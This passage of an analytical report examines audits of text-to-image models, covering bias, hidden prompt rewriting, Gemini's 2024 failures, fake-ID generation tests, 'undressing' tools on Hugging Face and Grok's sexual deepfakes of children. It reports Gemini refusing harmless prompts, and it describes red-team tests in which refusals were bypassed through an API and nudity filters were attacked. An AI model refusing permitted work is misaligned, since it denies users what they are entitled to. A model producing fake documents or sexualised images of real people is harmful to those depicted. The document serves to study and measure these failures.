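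The correction has spread slowly. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of fairness audits, uses the same engineer percentages, 10% against 25%, as its example of amplification. Other researchers have become more careful. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) does not estimate LAION's gender balance for "lawyer", because captions and prompts differ too much, and measures only how the bias changes with the sampling settings.

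The paradox doesn't help someone who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it changes the diagnosis. If the generator were exaggerating its training data, a developer would look for a fault in the training procedure, whereas if it is copying the way people write captions, rewriting the captions might work better, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) makes a different comparison, with labour statistics, which shows how far the data and the model together differ from the real workforce.

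### Labelling people who don't exist

An audit that uses labour surveys compares workers' own statements of their gender and ethnicity with labels that a classifier assigns to generated faces, because the people in the images can't describe themselves. Most audits also allow only two genders. The captioning model in *Stable Bias* never used the term "non-binary", and Seshadri and colleagues dropped every face that their classifier couldn't assign to one of two genders with at least 90% confidence, which probably removed many androgynous faces.

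Classifiers do quite well at the narrow task of guessing whether a picture is meant to show a man. In Contreras's study, a person agreed with the classifier on 135 of 140 images, and most of the disagreements involved problems such as a hidden face. But a few errors can distort a share that is close to zero, as they can with rare unsafe images.

Balestri's software classified nearly every face as white, but he also measured skin colour directly and placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from palest to darkest. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of the faces from Google's product were type III or darker, against 6% for OpenAI's. The two products therefore look equally narrow by race but very different by skin tone. Make-up and lighting may explain part of the difference. Google's pictures for that prompt were 99% women, often with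 blush and warm light on the cheeks, which the measurement registers as darker skin.

A precise count of who appears in generated pictures doesn't show whether people would find the pictures biased. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, asked people to judge pictures of occupations from five models and found that the standard bias measures only partly agreed with their judgements.

### When a language model writes the prompt

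Prompt rewriting complicates all of these audits. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received. In an early trial, OpenAI found that the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned GPT-4's instructions to make it describe more varied people. Someone who asked for "a portrait of a veterinarian" could then get several scenes, each generated from a prompt that described a particular kind of veterinarian.

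The effect on an audit is easy to work out. Let w be the share of rewritten prompts that specify a woman, u the share that still leave gender open, and m the share of women the model draws when the prompt is open. If the model follows the specified prompts, then:

observed share of women = w + u × m

Suppose the language model writes "woman" into 40% of the prompts, "man" into 40%, and leaves gender unspecified in the other 20%. If the image model draws women 10% of the time when gender is unspecified, 42% of the images the auditor sees will show women. If it draws them 90% of the time, the figure will be 58%. Two image models with opposite and extreme defaults therefore look moderate, and if the language model specifies gender in every prompt, the audit gives no information about the image model's default.

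This may be why audits of DALL·E 3 disagree. OpenAI's 2023 system card describes the model's default as white, female and youthful, but in OpenAI's 2025 comparison with GPT-4o, DALL·E 3 drew mostly men. In a small study, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL·E leaned towards women. They noticed during the experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts, and suspected this was the cause. The three tests used different prompts and possibly different rewriting, so their results could all be right.

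OpenAI judged the rewriting mainly by the rewritten prompts, checking whether GPT-4 added a description where it should and how varied the descriptions were. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0, on a scale where only the differences are meaningful. Adding a second rewriting step raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without it to keep the system simple and fast, so the released version achieved only about a fifth of the largest improvement OpenAI had measured.

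It also lists side effects. Early versions added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another person looked. In a prompt with a violinist and a guitarist, changing the guitarist from "Asian" to "African" changed the apparent ethnicity of the violinist, whom the prompt didn't describe.

With open models, researchers can study prompt processing separately from image generation. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image models that use a language model to process the prompt, and removed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to that language model. Words linked to demographic stereotypes became much less common in the processed text, so some of the bias in the pictures had arisen before image generation. Outsiders can't remove the system prompt from a hosted product, but if it returns the rewritten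 prompts, they can separately count the pictures whose rewritten prompt didn't specify gender.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested 27 systems, running the open models with default settings and using the commercial ones as customers receive them. This is a fair test of what users get, but ranking open models against commercial ones compares bare models with whole products. Balestri suggests that Google's strong lean towards women may be an over-correction of an older male bias. This is plausible, but he tested both products from the outside, so he can't determine whether the lean is a correction or an accident of training.

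### Gemini, February 2024

Google's best-known attempt to correct who appears in its generated images failed publicly. In early February 2024 its Gemini app began generating pictures of people, using a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the app refused to draw white people. Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February. According to Eastern Mirror (2024), Elon Musk accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister raised a possible breach of the country's IT law.

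Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts, and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one.

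The usual audit would have missed both faults. Counting faces in images of "a doctor" or "a football player" would have shown variety, because the first fault lay in prompts where the historical setting determined who should appear. The second fault was refusals, which produce no images to count, as with Titan.

Readers can learn little about Imagen 2 from the incident, because Raghavan doesn't explain what the tuning was. It could have been prompt rewriting, further training or both. If Google added variety by rewriting prompts, the pictures show only that Imagen 2 could follow an instruction to draw a Black Viking, which any good model can do. Google thought tuning was necessary, which suggests that the untuned model drew a narrower range of people, but the company published no figures from before or after.

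### Should a product correct representation by default?

Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics accused Google's culture of a "pro-diversity bias", while others saw an honest but clumsy attempt at variety. The underlying disagreement is about what a company should do when a user asks for an image of "a doctor" without giving further details.

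The case for correcting a model's defaults is that the system has to draw somebody, so leaving it alone is also a choice. The defaults then come from web pictures and captions, without anyone having intended them. Balestri's results show how arbitrary they can be, since no one would deliberately design a product that draws "a human being" as a man 99 times in 100 and "someone" as a woman. Users who want a particular kind of person can ask for one, but those who never think about it will get the default every time.

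Hidden rewrites also raise serious objections. They change what users asked for without telling them, and OpenAI concedes that they can alter a prompt's meaning, add their own biases and go against what the user wants. The target mix of people is also arbitrary, and OpenAI admits that it may not match the population of "every, or even any" culture. A company that picks the mix for hundreds of millions of people is making a political decision, and people who would have picked differently have a fair complaint, especially if they find out by accident.

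*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) accepts that any target for who appears in generated images is a value judgement, and proposes making the target visible. A language model rewrites the prompt towards a mix of people that the user has chosen or can inspect, and the system records that target so that others can compare the images with it. On four older models, this moved the images closer to equal shares without retraining. The method answers the complaint about secrecy, but most people never change a setting, so somebody still has to choose the default.

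The two sides disagree more about the target than about the method. Hardly anyone defends drawing a Black Nazi soldier when the prompt asks for a historical picture, and Google didn't either. A developer could therefore report separate error rates for drawing a single type of person when the prompt leaves the matter open and for adding variety where it doesn't belong, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Tuning only to reduce the first error can cause the second, as with Gemini's Vikings.

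## Tests of live products and records of real use

Users found the faults in Gemini's pictures of people within weeks, just by using the app. Outsiders can also deliberately test a product as customers get it. Such a test includes the prompt rewriting and filters that a test of a downloaded model leaves out. But the tester doesn't control those parts, usually can't see them, and can't tell when the company changes them.

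### Fake identity documents

In June 2026, AI or Not (2026), a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated images, published a test of 16 commercial image generators from 14 vendors. Its testers asked the generators for passports, driving licences and national identity cards, using requests that had circulated on the social network X since late April. They got a fake document "of some quality" in 69 of 75 attempts (92%).

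AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) graded each result as high-fidelity (plausible, with no noticeable defects), low-fidelity (recognisable but visibly flawed) or declined. Its 92% figure combines the first two grades, so a licence with garbled small print counts the same as a convincing one. Only five of the 16 models produced high-fidelity documents: Google's Gemini, ChatGPT with Images 2.0, Imagen 4 Ultra, Recraft v4 and xAI's Grok. If the testers spread their 75 attempts evenly, about 23 went to these five models, so convincing fakes made up at most about 31% of all attempts. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* nevertheless reported that most of the models could generate realistic documents.

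AI or Not has a commercial interest in the result, because its detector seems more useful when the generators look worse. It reports that the detector caught all 69 fakes, but that result is compatible with missing up to about 4% in the long run, and a detector that called every document fake would get the same score. The company's blog post gives no false-alarm rate for genuine documents. But the company's commercial interest doesn't mean it invented the 69 pictures. It published examples and notified the vendors two weeks before going public.

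A bigger problem is that there were only 75 attempts. The test covered 16 models, two ways of reaching them, 17 countries and 16 US states. One attempt per model for each country and state would take 528. With 75, each model got fewer than five on average. The 75 weren't a random sample of requests either, since the testers started from requests that people had shared because they worked. Even a random sample of that size would give the 92% a margin from about 84% to 96%.

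The test also gives little evidence of what a fake could be used to do. AI or Not judged only whether a document looked right to a person, not whether it would pass automated checks such as reading the machine-readable code in a passport. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* examined open-source and publicly accessible diffusion models and found that they imitate the surface of a document but consistently fail to reproduce its structural and forensic features. It concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that would survive forensic checks. Both findings can be true, because a picture that fools a hotel clerk can still fail an automated check.

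### Interface, account, date and country

In the test, ChatGPT and Recraft v4 refused to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps, but both complied through the developer interface (API), which lets other software call the model. AI or Not concludes that the safeguards are in the wrong place. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o make this plausible, because the system produced fewer unsafe images when the chat model could refuse requests, and a request through the API can skip the chat model.

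However, the testers used the API through Fal, a separate company that hosts image generators. Fal may choose some of the settings, and OpenAI let developers loosen the filters on at least one earlier model. The gap could come from OpenAI's API or from the way Fal set up its access to it. Chance could also play a part. If a product refused half of such requests at random, a tester who tried twice in the app and twice through the API would see two refusals and then two successes one time in 16.

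The account used in a test can affect the result, because companies can apply different rules to different users. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, found that X sometimes showed age-restricted pornography to accounts whose owners hadn't proved they were adults. That fault concerned viewing, but a company can use the same checks to decide who may generate a picture. A tester with a new, unverified account may therefore get a different result from a long-standing subscriber.

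The date of a test matters because products change quickly. AI or Not probably ran its tests between 29 April, when the requests began to circulate, and 18 May, when it notified the vendors. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5 and 2.6, so the June result for ChatGPT describes an older product. AI or Not identifies Google's model only as "Nano Banana", a name that covers several models.

Test results can also depend on the tester's country. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* (October 2026), users in the UK can no longer view, generate or share pornographic content with the standalone Grok service. A tester in London could truthfully report that Grok refuses such requests while a tester in another country reported that it complies.

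### One plain request on Hugging Face

Testers face fewer hidden settings on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. It hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked first by default. Seven of the top nine models complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, plainly worded request to undress that person.

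The researchers didn't try to get round a safeguard, so their test is much closer to what an ordinary user could do than a test with adversarial prompts. But they made only one request per model, so the result of seven out of nine can't show how often each model would comply. The report also doesn't explain why the other two models didn't produce the picture. They may have refused, or they may just be poor at editing. The nine prominent models don't represent the 2.9 million that the site hosts.

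A second check supports the finding. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of a filter on the output, usually the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and none had a filter on the prompt or the uploaded picture. The true share may be a little higher, because a Space can call an outside service whose filters wouldn't appear in the Space's code.

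IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts these models with ChatGPT and Gemini, which have safeguards against such requests. The contrast is fair, but AI Forensics reports no test of ChatGPT or Gemini, so its study can't show how large the difference is.

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin want the company to moderate the site better, but don't accuse it of making the tools. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Blocking those Spaces would stop only people who lack the hardware or skill to run the same model on their own computers, but they may well be the majority.

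### When an outside test and a developer's test disagree

In autumn 2026 the security company White Circle reported that newer image models from OpenAI and Google produced forbidden nude images more often under attack than their predecessors, according to EURweb. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's September card, which reported no significant change in unsafe images between Images 2.0 and 2.5.

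The two companies measured different things. OpenAI describes its prompts as a "fixed adversarial test set" covering every type of content that it tracks. Such a set shows whether a new model still handles the problems the company thought of when it wrote the prompts. A new model can do as well as its predecessor on the set and still have a weakness the set doesn't cover, which is what an outside attacker looks for. White Circle tested only for nudity and counted an attack as successful if any of three images broke the rules, which gives higher rates than counting single images.

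OpenAI's test was also too small to rule out White Circle's finding for sexual content. Images 2.0 had only about four failures in that category, and the new model had fewer. But even if the new model had failed eight times, the difference would not have been statistically significant, whichever prompts had failed.

Nobody has shown why the newer models did worse in White Circle's test. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports White Circle's guesses that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put capability ahead of safety. The first guess fits the results of *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, where newer models were better at drawing risky scenes that the prompt described clearly. Neither OpenAI nor White Circle is neutral, since OpenAI graded its own product and White Circle is campaigning for mandatory independent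 tests.

### A week of recorded requests

Tests show how a product responds to a request, but not how often people make such requests. Companies have that information and rarely publish it, so AI Forensics collected some itself. The group put its own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and spent a week recording what visitors submitted. Every visitor got an error message instead of a picture, and the researchers kept no account details or internet addresses.

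They received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted these, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model classified 73% as sexual, and the rest were ordinary editing tasks such as removing a background. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 655, or 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people such as celebrities.

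This is the most direct evidence here of what people ask an unfiltered image editor to do. It also shows that, contrary to the common view, deepfakes are not just a problem for film stars, although the researchers couldn't tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they didn't advertise their Spaces as tools for sexual content. That is a reasonable argument, but other features of the experiment could have pushed the figure up:

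- Requests aren't people. Suppose 100 visitors each asked for a new background once and left when they saw the error, while 50 visitors each tried five differently worded sexual requests. Then 71% of the requests would be sexual, although two-thirds of the visitors wanted something harmless. Without account details, nobody can correct for this.
- The researchers removed duplicates. If they compared only the words, 20 people who typed "remove background" would count once, whereas longer and more particular sexual requests would rarely match one another.
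- Someone who wants to restore an old photo can use ChatGPT or Gemini. Someone whose request those products refuse has more reason to try an unknown page on Hugging Face.

The 73% therefore describes requests to a few Spaces in one week. The rate could be higher or lower in other Spaces, and the figure can't be applied to ChatGPT. The figure for minors is even less certain, because the classifier had to judge age from pictures and short texts, and the report gives no error rate. If it mistook 3% of the adults in sexual requests for minors, about 22 of the 53 cases would be wrong. The remaining 31 requests, made in one week on pages that nobody had advertised, would still be alarming.

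### What text-only benchmarks miss

Benchmarks like I2P and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* can't include most of these requests, because it takes an uploaded photo to make them about a specific person.

A judge that sees only the finished picture can miss harm in a similar way. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague at her desk and asks for a picture of her in a bikini on a beach. A nudity detector will probably pass the result, and so might a person, because it looks like a holiday photo. The harm lies in the difference between the upload and the result, so a judge has to see the upload, the request and the result.

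Even then the judge can't tell whether the person in the photo consented. A clothes shop may want to show a consenting model in swimwear, and the image could be identical to the one in the colleague's case. A product can refuse all such edits, which blocks the shop and people editing photos of themselves, or it can allow them and trust the user to have consent. A good benchmark for edits would therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and report how many the system blocks. Its makers would need photos of volunteers, or AI-generated faces like the one AI Forensics used. Generated faces are safer but may not trigger filters that look for particular real people.

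People want a photo editor to keep faces recognisable, but how well it does so is also a measure of potential harm. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 retains more details when it edits, and acknowledges in the model's card that its greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards. An edit that undresses someone but changes her face does less damage than one that keeps her recognisable, though both add equally to a simple count of unsafe images.

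OpenAI's card covers uploaded pictures but gives no separate failure rate for them. It puts "image-based requests" and "compromising depictions of real people" in a catch-all category with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards. Sunburst probably failed on 15 of the 914 prompts in this category. If 100 of those prompts involved photos of real people, the failure rate for such photos could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among them.

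### Grok on X

The clearest case of this kind of harm came from Grok, which has an account on X that answers users' posts and image tools that accept photos. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photos of real people with a few words. They used it to undress children in photos, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed. Many of these images appeared on X itself, unlike pictures made in a private chat.

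That is why outsiders could count them at all. Vergnolle puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, and links to research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Outsiders don't have the company's records, so they normally estimate a total like this from a sample:

estimated total = number of images × share of the sample with the label

Suppose a group finds two million public images, labels 10,000 of them at random, and judges that 50 sexualise a child. That share, 0.5%, gives an estimated total of 10,000, with a margin of error from about 7,400 to 13,200. If the labelling wrongly marks one harmless image in a thousand, about 10 of the 50 are mistakes and the estimate falls to about 8,000. Counting images that users had deleted or made privately would raise it. Such an estimate is good evidence of scale but not an exact count.

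Vergnolle calls the images child sexual abuse material, while Ofcom more cautiously describes sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, that "may amount to illegal content". The definition matters because a sexualised picture of a child can be deeply harmful even where it doesn't meet a country's legal definition of such material.

Counts of AI-generated abuse images depend heavily on the method. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that qualified as such material under UK law, according to Watson. That was about 40% more than in all of 2025. The estimate for Grok alone is more than three times as large, although it covers a much shorter period. The two figures are compatible because the charity counts only the images its analysts have found and classified, not all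 that exist. The increase in the charity's count could reflect more abuse or more searching, and its totals don't show which model made the images.

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from early January in which X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Such a warning may deter some people, but it doesn't change what the system produces. By October, the company had also added the UK limits on pornographic content in the standalone Grok service and stopped companion chatbots such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations.

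These limits concern only pornography, but a legal-looking picture of a real woman in her underwear can also humiliate her. CNA also reports that Reuters found Grok still generating sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said that the person had not consented. The request alone contained enough information for a filter to refuse it.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the UK's Online Safety Act. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom said it had been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. It had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X hasn't, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before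 the final decision. Ofcom also got X to close the gap that let unverified accounts see pornography.

The European Commission's own investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December 2026. The act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines under that law so far, including one of €120 million for X in December 2025. That fine came before users made the pictures in January, so it can't be a penalty for them.

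In the same week as Vergnolle's article, the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" tools. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules like this one or should enforce those it already has. The case for enforcement first is strong, since a law that already required X to assess its risks did not prevent the scandal. But that law governs platforms, and many undressing tools run on small websites that it was not written for. Regulators will also have to define "reasonable" in the new ban by deciding how many requests a product may get wrong, with which photos and according to which judge.

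The Grok case shows that people used a mainstream product to do this to real people, in large numbers, which no benchmark can show. It doesn't provide an unsafe output rate, because outsiders can see many of the pictures Grok made but not the requests it refused or the harmless edits it made in private. Ofcom is examining X's procedures, so even a finding against the company may not include such a rate.

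### Four billion images a week

Even a very low rate of unsafe images can mean a large number of them when a product is popular. OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week covers ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, Mediasat reports. In September the company gave a figure of 3 billion, which The Next Web noted had not been independently audited. If both figures are right and cover the same products, the weekly total grew by a third in about two months. At a constant unsafe rate, the number of unsafe images would also have grown by a third.

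At 4 billion images a week, an unsafe rate of 0.01%, or one image in 10,000, would mean 400,000 unsafe images a week. OpenAI has not published its rate, so the table shows a range. The last column gives the number of ordinary images a tester would have to check, finding none unsafe, to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than the one in the first column.

| Unsafe share of all images | Unsafe images a week | Ordinary images to check |
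| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 40,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4,000 | 3,000,000 |

It is tempting to use a published rate in place of the missing one, such as the 1.72% for Images 2.6 Sunburst. Multiplied by 4 billion, it gives about 69 million unsafe images a week, but only if every poster, birthday card and logo is as risky as OpenAI's hard prompts. Multiplying by the share of hard requests as well corrects this, but leaves out the ordinary requests that go wrong. The full calculation has a term for each:

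everyday rate = s × r_hard + (1 − s) × r_ordinary

Here s is the share of hard requests, and r_hard and r_ordinary are the unsafe rates on hard and ordinary requests. If one request in 1,000 is hard, the first term gives the same 69,000 unsafe images a week as before. If ordinary requests produce an unsafe image one time in 100,000, they add about 40,000. The values of s and r_ordinary are invented for this example, and changing either by a factor of ten would change the total a great deal.

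The AI Forensics study measured a mix of requests, but its 61% can't be used as the value of s. Its visitors had come to unfamiliar pages with no visible filters, while ChatGPT's users include schoolchildren making posters. Many ChatGPT users also know that it refuses such requests. The 1.72% may not be the right value for r_hard either, because OpenAI chose how many prompts to write about each type of harm, and real users won't ask for them in the same proportions. Real users will also differ in whether they try again after a refusal.

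The direct way to find the everyday rate is to draw a random sample of the images that users actually received and have people judge them. In a sample of 100,000, a true rate of 0.01% would produce about ten unsafe images, enough to estimate the weekly total of unsafe images at between about 190,000 and 740,000. Only OpenAI can do this, and its staff would have to look at private pictures, some of them family photos, which is a serious objection. The company could reduce the number of private pictures staff see by having a classifier pick out suspicious images for closer review and checking only a small sample of the others. OpenAI writes in its September card that it has studied how harms appear in real use, so it probably has some of this information already.
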